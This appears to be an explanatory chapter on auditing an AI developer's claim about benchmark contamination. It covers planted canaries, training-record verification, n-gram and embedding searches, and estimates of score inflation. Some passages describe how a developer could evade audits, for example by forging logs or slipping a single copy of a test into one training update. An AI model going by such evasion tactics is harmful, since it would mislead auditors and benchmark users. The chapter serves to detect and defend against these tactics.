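An auditor who arrives before training can plant items in the live data pipeline. For example, the auditor could hide a different string of random words in a supplier's delivery, a stored user conversation and a batch of contractors' work, then check which strings appear in the corpus that Alder presents as complete. If a string is missing, Alder may have filtered it out before training, so the auditor also needs to test whether the model learned it.

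*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) describes a sound way to do this. The auditor writes, for example, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and plants only that one. If the model was not trained on the planted string, it would have only a one in 1,000 chance of giving that string a higher probability than all the others. The strings differ only by chance, which avoids the mismatched comparison questions that led LLM Dataset Inference to wrong results.

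It is too late to plant anything for Heron 2, but some test designers have already planted canary strings, which Zhang and colleagues describe as unique codes put in test files so that developers can filter those files out. A model that can produce the code was probably trained on the test, or at least on a page that mentions the code. Failure to produce the code doesn't rule out training on the questions, because many copies of the test lack the code and a developer can strip it out.

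The auditor can also check whether passages the model has memorized appear in the supplied data. According to the 2024 work on membership inference, long passages of training text recovered from a model are sound evidence that the model trained on them. The auditor could prompt Heron 2 with the openings of many books, web pages and problem collections, and search the supplied data for any long passage that it continues word for word. If the passage isn't there, a source is probably missing, unless the text is so formulaic that the model could have produced it without having seen it. This check doesn't depend on Alder's records, and Alder can't remove a memorized passage from weights it has already released. But models reproduce only a small part of their training data, so the auditor may find nothing even when a lot of data is missing.

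### Verification from training records

Researchers have also tried to test whether the stated data could have produced the final weights. Repeating the whole training run and comparing the results takes as much computation as the original run. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that developers keep their checkpoints so that an auditor could repeat only the parts of training between some of them. Other researchers soon found ways to forge such records.

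Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to make forgery harder. Their auditor receives the data in the order of training, the code and settings, and the series of checkpoints. One test relies on the fact that a language model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For a document $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, they measure

$$M(d,W)=\text{average loss on unseen text}-\text{loss on } d,$$

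where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. In a genuine record, $M$ jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$, then slowly fades. If the jump is absent, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the document.

Their second defense prevents a developer from finding a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. The developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from a fingerprint of the entire dataset. Changing one bit of one document gives a completely different order, which would no longer match the pattern of jumps.

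With a sample of 1% of the documents, these tests use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training. The auditor also reruns any suspicious stretches of training, which takes more computing power. Choi and colleagues tried the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. They caught records that joined two different runs together, records with invented checkpoints, and claims to have used data that the model was never trained on.

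Contamination is the opposite problem, in which the developer has used data that it doesn't list. The memorization test can't detect such additions, since the auditor doesn't know which text to try. Rerunning a stretch of training can, and did when Choi and colleagues added outside material amounting to 5% of one of the 18 stretches between checkpoints. But 5% of a stretch was about 25 million tokens, enough for about 160 copies of FieldMath. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of data added in only a few places.

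A contamination auditor has an advantage here because they know the suspect text. They could measure $M$ for the FieldMath questions at every checkpoint and look for a sudden jump. Choi and colleagues did not test this use, and the model might forget the questions before the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues also found that memorization looks weaker near the end of training, the stage at which contamination most worried the Olmo 3 team.

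The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become part of the data, so the data isn't known in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions this limitation. It also lists how to verify that a model did *not* train on a given sample as a topic for future research, and this is what Alder claims about the FieldMath solutions.

Reruns are also hard to compare because different types of chip round numbers slightly differently, and over many steps the differences add up until two runs of the same training produce different weights. A dishonest developer can blame a discrepancy on this. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved the problem for small models. The developer trains with more decimal precision than it needs, rounds the results as it goes, and logs the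 direction of rounding in close cases so that the auditor can copy it. If the developer is honest, the two runs then match exactly. If they don't match, the auditor and developer compare fingerprints of their checkpoints at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they diverged, and so on. With a million checkpoints, about 20 comparisons would locate the step where the runs diverged. But the largest model tested had 117 million parameters, and the auditor still had to repeat the entire run.

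*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most practical system so far. The software runs alongside training and writes a signed record of every update to the weights, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after. It also immediately repeats a random sample of about 1% of the updates, using the data the developer declared. If the result differs, something else went into the update. The record also lets an outsider check whether a given text was in the declared data. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model split between two chips, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory. However, the system performs best when a model is split this way.

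Liu and Sharma detected added data almost every time when the amount was large enough to poison a model, according to earlier research. They found that the method of Choi and colleagues could not do this reliably. However, they spread the additions evenly over the training run. If only a repeated update can expose tampering, the chance of catching a developer who tampers with $k$ updates is

$$1-(1-0.01)^k,$$

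or 63% for 100 updates, but only 1% for a single one. A large model may process 15 million tokens in one update, and FieldMath would take up a hundredth of that. A developer could therefore slip in one copy of the test with little risk. One copy would probably do little for the score, and a developer that repeated the test in hundreds of updates would almost certainly get caught.

The system has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help with Heron 2. It also runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or alter the scrambled program that signs the record. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that each step used data it had committed to in advance, without revealing that data, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that they still require a lot of computation.

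### Honest errors and deliberate concealment

*AS 2401* distinguishes fraud from error by intent. A missing contract or accounts that don't add up may be signs of fraud, but people also lose documents and make bookkeeping mistakes. At Alder, a contractor might deliver a dataset late and nobody adds it to the inventory, which would be an honest error. If a team leader trained the model on the FieldMath solutions and then deleted the file, that would be concealment. The standard warns that procedures that detect errors may miss fraud, because people who commit fraud withhold evidence, forge documents and sometimes agree on a story.

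| Procedure | Against honest error | Against concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the inventory with invoices and storage | finds forgotten datasets | works only if the dataset left a trace elsewhere |
| Tracing between logs and files | finds files that staff left out or mislabeled | fails if someone has altered the logs |
| Reconciling token counts | finds large omissions | fails if someone has substituted or padded data |
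| Fingerprints from the time of training | finds files that have changed since | stops later substitution if an outsider holds the fingerprints |
| Interviews and signed statements | often the quickest way to explain a gap | weak, though separate interviews may expose contradictions |
| Planted items | show which sources the inventory misses | work if the developer can't recognize them |
| Text that the model recites | points to missing sources | works without the developer's records, but only for memorized text |
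| Rerunning training steps | finds undocumented data | strong for the steps that the auditor reruns |

Several of these procedures work better when the company doesn't know what to expect. *AS 2401* suggests counting stock on unexpected dates and checking for "hollow squares", stacks of goods with nothing in the middle. Alder's auditor could choose the training steps on the day of the audit and ask for the documents within the hour, leaving the company little time to invent consistent records. These procedures would not catch a company whose engineers and managers all lied and had prepared a consistent set of false logs before the auditor arrived, but that would involve many people, any of whom could later reveal it.

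The auditor should probably spend most of the budget for reruns on fine-tuning. A developer that wanted to raise a score with little effort would add the questions late, when the model is more likely to remember them, and fine-tuning is short enough to repeat in full. If Heron 2's fine-tuning on example answers used 15 billion tokens, repeating it would take about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. Alder could run it on the same type of chip, with the same settings, while the auditor watched. If the weights matched exactly, the auditor could rule out undeclared data in that stage, provided the rerun started from the right checkpoint and used only the declared files. The reinforcement learning stage would be harder to repeat, because a small rounding difference can change the model's next attempt and therefore the data for every later step.

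## Searching the corpus for test questions

Once the auditor has good evidence that Alder Labs has supplied all of Heron 2's training data, the search for FieldMath questions can begin. Financial auditors usually check a sample. If 6 of 300 invoices are wrong, about 2% of the rest probably are too, and the auditor can estimate the total error. This works for errors that are fairly common, but leaked test questions can be extremely rare and still matter. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 billion documents in a corpus contain FieldMath questions. The chance that a random sample of 300 documents includes at least one of them is

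$$1-\left(1-\frac{10^3}{10^{10}}\right)^{300}\approx 0.00003,$$

or 3 in 100,000. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need a sample of about 30 million documents, and finding one leak would reveal little about which questions the other 999 documents contain.

Real leaks can be almost as rare. The filter described in *FLUX* flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, so a sample of 300 would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of including one. Yet those 243 documents overlapped with 517 benchmark entries. Leaks also cluster. About two thirds of the documents removed in *K2-Horizon* came from four datasets, and nobody could have been sure in advance which four. The auditor therefore has to search the whole corpus.

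### Reading the corpus once

The usual method is simple. Adapted to Alder's assertion, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published has five steps:

1. Remove capital letters, spacing and ordinary punctuation from the 500 questions and 500 solutions.
2. Cut each text into overlapping runs of 13 units, and store every run in a hash table, which lets a program check almost instantly whether it contains a given entry. Store the question number and position with each run.
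3. Read each training document once, clean it in the same way, and look up each of its 13-unit runs in the table.
4. For each hit, mark the units of the question or solution that the run covers.
5. At the end of the document, record how much of each text the marks cover, then clear them before reading the next document.

Clearing the marks ensures that fragments from unrelated web pages don't add up to a match. Texts shorter than 13 units need a separate table, because under Alder's rule they match only if a document contains the whole text. If FieldMath has 150,000 units, the main table will hold fewer than 140,000 runs, few enough to fit easily in a laptop's memory.

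The marks give the token overlap, the share of a text's units that lie inside a match. Jaccard overlap, the share of the text's runs that match, falls much more after a slight edit. For example, a 40-word question has 28 runs of 13 words. Changing the 20th word breaks 13 of these runs, so Jaccard overlap falls to 15/28, or 54%, while token overlap falls only to 39/40. Alder's rule uses token overlap within one document and would easily catch this edited copy. But changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words leaves no run of 13 intact, so every measure falls to zero.

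Searching a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost about $210, assuming that one processor core can check a million tokens per second and that a core-hour costs five cents. The search would take about 4,200 core-hours. A machine with 128 cores would finish in about 33 hours, though slow disks could make it take longer.

The auditor could instead index the corpus, which takes much more work at the start but makes later searches fast. *Infini-gram mini* reports indexing 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual cores, and estimates that 75 such machines would need 19 hours. Indexing therefore takes over 30 times the computation of the single pass above. Once the index is built, a program can count the copies of a short phrase in under a second. An auditor who finds a suspicious web page can then search for other pages from the same source without rereading the whole corpus.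 The index would have to stay in the secure room, because anyone who had it could reconstruct the text.

### False alarms

Much of the text that a benchmark shares with a corpus does not come from leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues categorized the matches they found in the Pile, a public corpus.

| Type of match | Benchmark | Text in both the benchmark and the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | APPS (programming problems) | "The first line of the input contains a single integer n" |
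| Common sequence | HumanEval | the words for zero to nine, each paired with its digit |
| Quotation | NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | a passage from the end of Charlotte Brontë's novel *Villette* |
| Long name | a test of filling in missing product data | the full model name of a Nikon camera lens |
| Leaked question | MMLU | a statement in algebra about subgroups of subgroups |

Only the last row looks like a leak, but its statement is a well-known false claim that algebra textbooks warn students about, so the Pile may contain it for reasons unrelated to MMLU.

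Shared sources can produce many false alarms. *MiST* (2026) describes training data for a cybersecurity model, whose developers removed any sample that shared even one run of 13 tokens with a benchmark. This removed 3.78% of the candidate samples. Most of these were synthetic texts built from MITRE and CVE records, which are public catalogs of attack methods and software flaws, and some shared identifiers with the benchmark questions. A developer cleaning its data can accept this because it loses only some harmless text. But an auditor who published 3.78% as a contamination rate would probably be accusing the developer falsely.

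Multiple-choice tests cause a similar problem. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two unrelated algebra questions with the same four options, "True, True", "False, False" and so on, which are long enough on their own to trigger a 10-gram match. An auditor can avoid this by searching for the question without its options, or by giving rare words more weight than common ones, as in *IronLLM*.

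Alder's match rule would exclude most of these cases, but the auditor should still open every document that meets it, since there should be few of them. If a match looks harmless, the auditor should count it anyway and explain it in the report, because dropping it would mean changing the criteria after seeing the result.

### What a search for copied text misses

Of the 197,149 matches that the K2-Horizon developers removed, about 172,000 were nearly exact copies. This is weak evidence that altered copies are rare, because a search for shared runs of words would find few heavily altered copies even if there were many.

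Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that light rephrasing can hide a test question from an n-gram search. They had a language model rephrase questions until the search no longer flagged them. In one arithmetic problem, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the problem changed just as little. They then built test sets of 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs from three MMLU subjects. A 10-gram search found none of the rephrased questions, whether in English or translated into Chinese.

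They also found altered questions in real data. A sample of the Stack, a public collection of code, contained rephrased versions of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. CodeAlpaca, a fine-tuning dataset generated by an OpenAI model, contained 21. The overlap in CodeAlpaca could have happened without cheating, because a model asked to write short programming exercises will produce some that already exist.

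Two studies from 2026 searched much more data and reached very different totals. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) searched 1.4 trillion tokens of educational web text for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Its tool represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning, so it can match a phrase even if someone has replaced, added or dropped a word. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and this looser matching added 36. The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches, of which 18 were lightly edited copies and 11 were the same problem with different numbers.

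Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that, however they are worded, would teach a model to solve a test question. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces. They then ran several developers' decontamination methods on the duplicates. No single method would have removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the methods combined would have removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

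These studies probably reached different results mainly because they counted different things. Yoneda and colleagues' tool compares text word by word, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone a question that someone has rewritten from scratch. Spiesberger and colleagues count a match whenever the test question is a special case of a task in the corpus. One of their examples is an MBPP exercise that turns a list of lists into a single list. Any large collection of Python code almost certainly contains a function that does this. Their finding of 100% therefore partly reflects how elementary MBPP is, although training on duplicates did raise scores in several of their experiments.

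The percentage also depends on how many training examples the searcher checks for each problem. For 28% of the Codeforces problems, the training example ranked as most similar was a duplicate. When the researchers checked the 100 most similar examples in each dataset, the figure rose to 76%, and they expect it would rise further if they checked more. An assertion about paraphrases would have to specify both what counts as a duplicate and how many examples to check, or the developer and its critics could each choose the number they preferred.

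Test questions that appear in the corpus with different numbers are the hardest matches to classify. Yoneda and colleagues found a MATH question about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The corpus contained the same question with 139 and 19, followed by its solution. A model that learned the method from this page would be learning as students do from a textbook, but a model that had seen a close variant of every test question would get an inflated score. Yang and colleagues left this case open for debate. It makes sense for an audit to report these matches separately from paraphrases.

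### Searching by meaning

Alder's assertion covers only copied text, so its auditor could stop after the n-gram search. A developer that makes a claim about paraphrases needs a further search, and most versions of it follow a method that Yang and colleagues proposed. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program compares the vector $u$ of a test question with the vector $v$ of a training passage by their cosine similarity,

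$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For each test question, the program picks out the most similar passages, and a language model then judges whether each one is really the same question.

The judge is necessary because no similarity threshold works everywhere. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited questions in abstract algebra but was too strict for sociology, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the pairs above 0.8 were real duplicates. But *What Should We Remove?* (2026), a study of training tasks for reinforcement learning, found that 88% of the sampled tasks removed by a 0.80 threshold were false alarms. The studies used different data and definitions, so neither figure is likely to hold for Alder's corpus.

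*What Should We Remove?* compared eight removal policies. On data not used for tuning, only one had both precision of at least 0.90 and recall above 0.90. That policy removed clear matches automatically and sent ambiguous ones to a language model. On the tuning data, its precision fell short of the target. The recall figure covers only pairs that the search had already picked out as candidates, so it doesn't account for duplicates the search missed.

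Searching a corpus of 15 trillion tokens by meaning would cost about $220,000, a thousand times as much as searching it for n-grams. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 chips, or 384 chip-hours, to compute vectors for 260 gigabytes of text. At four bytes per token, the corpus comes to about 60 terabytes, so the same method would take roughly 89,000 chip-hours at $2.50 each. An AI company could afford this, but the auditor's budget might not cover it.

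Searching a 1% sample of the pretraining data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did, takes less computation and can prove that duplicates exist, but a document that occurs once has a 99% chance of being outside the sample. For FieldMath, the auditor could instead use a small, fast program to pick out documents that contain mathematics, and compute vectors only for those. This would work as long as the program missed few relevant documents, and the auditor would have to measure how many it missed.

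The judge also makes mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, a small Google model, with their own labels for 190 pairs. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs they had labeled as the same problem. It missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the test question was a special case of the training problem, and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. If the auditor takes 100 candidates for each of 500 FieldMath questions, the judge has to assess 50,000 pairs. If nearly all of them are harmless, it could raise up to 2,750 false alarms at that error rate. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the pairs the first one flagged. In an audit, both models would have to run inside the secure room, since sending documents to another company's service would leak the data.

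People have to settle the borderline cases. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that its developers manually checked every training sample that was very similar to a problem from the mathematics and science tests they considered most likely to leak. It still says that their filters "cannot rule out all leakage". If an assertion allowed five paraphrased questions, a single borderline decision could change the verdict. Two mathematicians should therefore classify each pair separately, without knowing the running total, and a third should settle disagreements. The auditor should publish the number of disagreements, because many disagreements would mean that the definition of a paraphrase was too vague.

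### Measuring recall with planted items

If a search finds nothing, readers need to know its recall, which is the share of the test questions in the corpus that it would find. Recall can be surprisingly low, as it was in OpenMined's demonstration. The auditor can measure it by planting known test questions, or altered copies of them, in the text that the search program reads.

The auditor should prepare several kinds of altered copy and keep their results separate. Suppose the auditor plants 200 items of each kind among Alder's documents and runs both the n-gram search and the search by meaning. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

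| Planted version | Found | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 200 of 200 | 100% | 98–100% |
| Copy with different formatting | 194 of 200 | 97% | 94–99% |
| Paraphrase in English | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Translation | 130 of 200 | 65% | 58–71% |

Recall across all rows combined is 85.5%, but this figure is not meaningful because the auditor could raise it by planting more exact copies. The first two rows matter most for Alder's assertion. The auditor should also plant partial copies with slightly more and slightly less than half of a question, to check that the program applies the rule correctly at that cutoff.

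Recall also helps the auditor interpret what the search finds. Dividing the number of questions found by the recall gives an estimate of the true number. If the search finds no paraphrases, the auditor can calculate how likely that result would be if there were really $m$ paraphrases. With recall $r$, the chance of missing them all is

$$(1-r)^m,$$

which, at a recall of 80%, is 20% for one paraphrase but only 0.8% for three. The formula assumes that the search misses each one independently. If a single contractor rewrote all the questions in the same unusual style, the search might miss every one of them.

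Auditors have to run planted items through the whole search. Yang and colleagues' 200 pairs were a useful test of whether a method can recognize a rephrased question placed next to the original. In an audit, the program must first find the rephrased question among billions of passages. If it keeps only the 100 passages most similar to each question, harmless but similar texts can take the place of a real paraphrase, and this becomes more likely as the corpus grows. A test on a small extract would therefore overstate recall.

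The planted items should also resemble real leaks. If a language model writes all the paraphrases and a model from the same family judges them, the measured recall may be too high. The auditor could get some items from human translators and copy others from web pages that discuss the test. The staff who run Alder's machines shouldn't know which items the auditor has planted or where. All of them must go into a temporary copy of the data, because the audit itself would contaminate the next model, Heron 3, if Alder trained it on the planted items.

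The auditor should report the recall for each kind of alteration, who wrote the planted items, and how they wrote them. A reader can then see, for example, that the search was almost certain to find an exact copy but would have missed about a third of the translations. A developer that wants a stronger statement about translations can pay for a better search.

### Fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning tasks

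The data for the later stages of training is small enough to search much more thoroughly than pretraining data. Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset is six terabytes, while the three fine-tuning datasets that Spiesberger and colleagues searched total about 4.4 gigabytes. At the speed they reported, computing vectors for all the fine-tuning data would take less than an hour on eight chips. An auditor could search every example by meaning, check more candidates for each question and have people read far more of them.

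A single leaked test question could also have a much greater effect in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model attempts the same task repeatedly. In pretraining, a web page may pass through the model once among trillions of tokens. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA had the model make 16 attempts at each task in the general reinforcement learning stage.

A search can miss even exact copies of test questions, as happened with Olmo 3. The Olmo team had searched for benchmark questions and reported a score on ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles copied word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues stress that they could find the copies only because the team publishes its data, and that it would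 be unfair to conclude that Olmo is more contaminated than other models.

Besides its description, a reinforcement learning task may include an answer key, a program that checks the answer, and files for the model to work on, and any of these could come from a benchmark. *Tmax* (2026) reports a 13-gram comparison of task descriptions from several training sets for agents that use a computer's command line. It found no overlap for the developers' own dataset and at most 0.5% for the others. That is reassuring about the descriptions, but a task with a new description could still contain a benchmark's files, so the auditor has to search every part of the task.

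For programming tasks, the auditor can also run the code. If the official solution to a benchmark problem passes the checking program of a training task, the two problems may be the same, even if their descriptions look different. This works only when both problems use the same input and output format, and very simple problems will produce some false alarms. Still, it could catch duplicates that both an n-gram search and a language model would miss.

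A developer can also train for a particular test without copying any of its questions. NVIDIA built a training environment for financial research to teach the skills measured by the Vals.ai Finance Agent benchmark. It gave the model the same tools in training and testing, compared its training questions with the benchmark's categories, and generated new questions to fill the gaps. NVIDIA describes this openly, and practicing the skills a benchmark measures is not cheating. But this training could raise the benchmark score more than it improves the model's financial work in general, and even a perfect search for leaked questions would not detect it.

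## Estimating whether overlap raised the score

Suppose the auditor finds 40 of the 500 FieldMath questions in Heron 2's training data. Alder's claim that no more than five are present is then false, but the model might have scored 81% without them. Later training may have erased what the model learned from the questions, the data may have included them without their solutions, or the model may have been able to solve them anyway. But the 40 questions could also have raised the score by as much as eight points, which is more than Alder's three-point lead.

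Some of the overlap in GPT-3's training data probably did little to raise its scores. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that OpenAI's search flagged more than 90% of the questions in three reading tests. In every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. Overlap is more serious when it includes the answers. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared over 20 models and found that most scored highest on questions that appeared online with their answers.

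### Comparing flagged and clean questions

The usual method is to compare the model's accuracy on the flagged questions with its accuracy on the rest. This requires only the list of flagged questions and the model's result on each question.

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions, of which the search flags 200. The model answers 170 of the flagged questions correctly (85%) and 560 of the 800 clean ones (70%), for an overall score of 73%. The gap is 15 points, with a standard error of

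$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{200}+\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{800}}=0.03,$$

or 3 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 9 to 21 points, and chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

The effect on the overall score is much smaller than the 15-point gap between flagged and clean questions, because most of the questions are clean. Dropping the flagged 20% lowers the score by 3 points (20% of 15), from 73% to 70%. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* calls this difference the "estimated performance gain". For the largest Llama 1 model, it was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Those estimates may be too high, because the researchers chose the match rules that showed the clearest effects.

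Another way to rule out chance is to remove the same number of questions at random, many times, and see how often the score falls as far as it did without the leaked questions. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) did this 100 times for a model that answers spoken questions. On one test, no random removal lowered the score as much as removing the leaked questions did. In the invented example, removing 200 random questions would typically move the score by about 0.7 points, so a fall of 3 points is well outside the normal range. But neither calculation can separate questions the model memorized from questions that are easy.

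### When the flagged questions are easier

Leaked questions are likely to be easier than average. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists often write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. Spiesberger and colleagues likewise found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. But leaked questions can also be harder than average, as they probably were for GPT-4 on the LSAT.

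OpenAI ran into this problem with PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Its search flagged 29% of the questions, and GPT-3's score was 3 points lower without them. But the score of a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, dropped by a similar amount, so OpenAI suspected the flagged questions were just easier. It could not prove this, so it published the score with an asterisk.

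To correct for difficulty, the auditor needs comparable models that never saw the flagged questions. Suppose such models also do better on those questions, by 8 points:

| | 200 flagged questions | 800 clean questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Comparison models | 76% | 68% | 8 points |

Only the excess of 7 points is then a sign of contamination, and the estimated inflation of the overall score is

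$$0.20\times(15-8)=1.4\text{ points},$$

less than half of the original 3.

This estimate is also much less certain than the original gap. If the 8 points came from a single comparison model, and the errors in the two gaps were independent, the 95% interval for the excess would run from about −2 to 16 points, so the inflation could be anything from zero to about 3 points. Comparing the models question by question should narrow this range, since they answer the same questions. The comparison models should also have similar scores to the audited one, because a model that gets 98% of the clean questions right cannot do 8 points better on the easy ones.

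The correction assumes that a leaked question helps the model only with that question, but it may also help with others. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. An auditor comparing the halves would have found no gap and missed the entire gain. On ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the half the model had seen and 6.5 on the other. Some of these gains may have come from the worked reasoning in the training examples, which a stronger model had written. Even so, a small gap between flagged and clean questions does not rule out an inflated score.

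### Where comparison models could come from

The safest comparison is a model that finished training before the test existed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used only two such models for GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, because few language models had been trained only on older data. Those two, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, were far weaker than the models under study. FieldMath is newer, so Alder's auditor would have better candidates, but models improve so quickly that even one from the previous year may not be comparable. Some FieldMath problems may also be older than the test, if its writers adapted them from textbooks.

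An auditor could instead use a model with public training data and search that data for the questions. Such models tend to be weaker than the best commercial ones, and their data also contains a lot of benchmark material. A smaller model from the same developer, like the one OpenAI used for PIQA, is easier to get. But it has usually trained on the same leaked questions, and if it memorized some of them, subtracting its gap would remove part of the real effect from the estimate.

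An auditor has to check each base model individually, because even a model with no fine-tuning can have memorized test questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four public base models by giving each a few solved examples and a test question, then letting it continue writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same tests, reproducing 96% of HumanEval's problems with their official solutions and 80% of GSM8K's with their final answers. DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

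Qin and colleagues also recalculated the scores with every reproduced question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The drop is a useful warning, but it overstates the inflation, because the model could presumably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. The same rule would cut the score in the invented example from 73% to 56%.

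### Writing fresh questions

A tester who can only query the model can compare its scores on the old test and on new questions of the same kind. Making the new questions equally difficult is hard. For GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modeled on GSM8K, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write problems with the same number of steps, then matched the sizes of the answers. Other people who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in 15 minutes.

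Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of 2024 showed little difference. The leading models may still have seen GSM8K, because a model that has memorized the old questions will show no gap if it can also solve the new ones.

Later studies have often altered existing questions, which takes less work than writing new ones. *MathConstruct* (2025) tested 12 models on olympiad-style problems and on reworded versions of them. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points lower on the reworded ones, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested, since one such result among 12 could easily be luck.

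MaxxBench, from October 2026, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When Qin and colleagues ran it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, and training on similar tasks could also cause such a drop, so an auditor cannot tell from these scores whether the test itself was in the corpus.

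In Alder's dispute, fresh questions would give only a rough estimate of how much overlap raised Heron 2's score. Even if FieldMath's owner wrote 500 new problems of exactly the same difficulty, the difference between Heron 2's scores on the old and new problems would have a margin of error of about 5 points, which is more than Heron 2's lead over the nearest rival.

### Training with and without the leaked questions

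The most direct method is to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the leaked questions. This removes the difficulty problem, especially if the experimenter chooses the leaked questions at random. The method requires the training data, the training code and a lot of computing power, so in practice the developer would have to run the experiment on a smaller model while the auditor watched.

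In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how much better each model did on those questions than on 10,000 similar ones they had left out of the training data.

| What they varied | What stayed the same | Advantage on leaked questions |
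|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 350 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | 11 points with 4 copies, 25 with 12, 51 with 144 |
| Size of model | 4 copies, 7 billion tokens | 5 points with 124 million parameters, 20 with 1.6 billion |
| Amount of training | 12 copies, 124 million parameters | 18 points with 5 billion tokens, none measurable with 37 billion |

The gain from seeing benchmark questions can also fade if training continues on new text. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. In one small model, even the effect of 144 copies eventually disappeared. But *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated this kind of test in another training run and found that 144 copies still had a significant effect after a similar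 period of further training, so an auditor can't assume that later training removes the effect.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted test questions at random, up to 256 times each. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, and models could forget texts that appeared only early in training.

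These experiments used mostly multiple-choice tests, where a faint memory of the right option may be enough to raise the score. A model that has to write out a solution needs to remember much more. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test into the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near those of models trained without the test, but at around 100 copies they jumped. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. They mostly vanished when the models chose tokens more randomly, because one wrong token can keep a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution.

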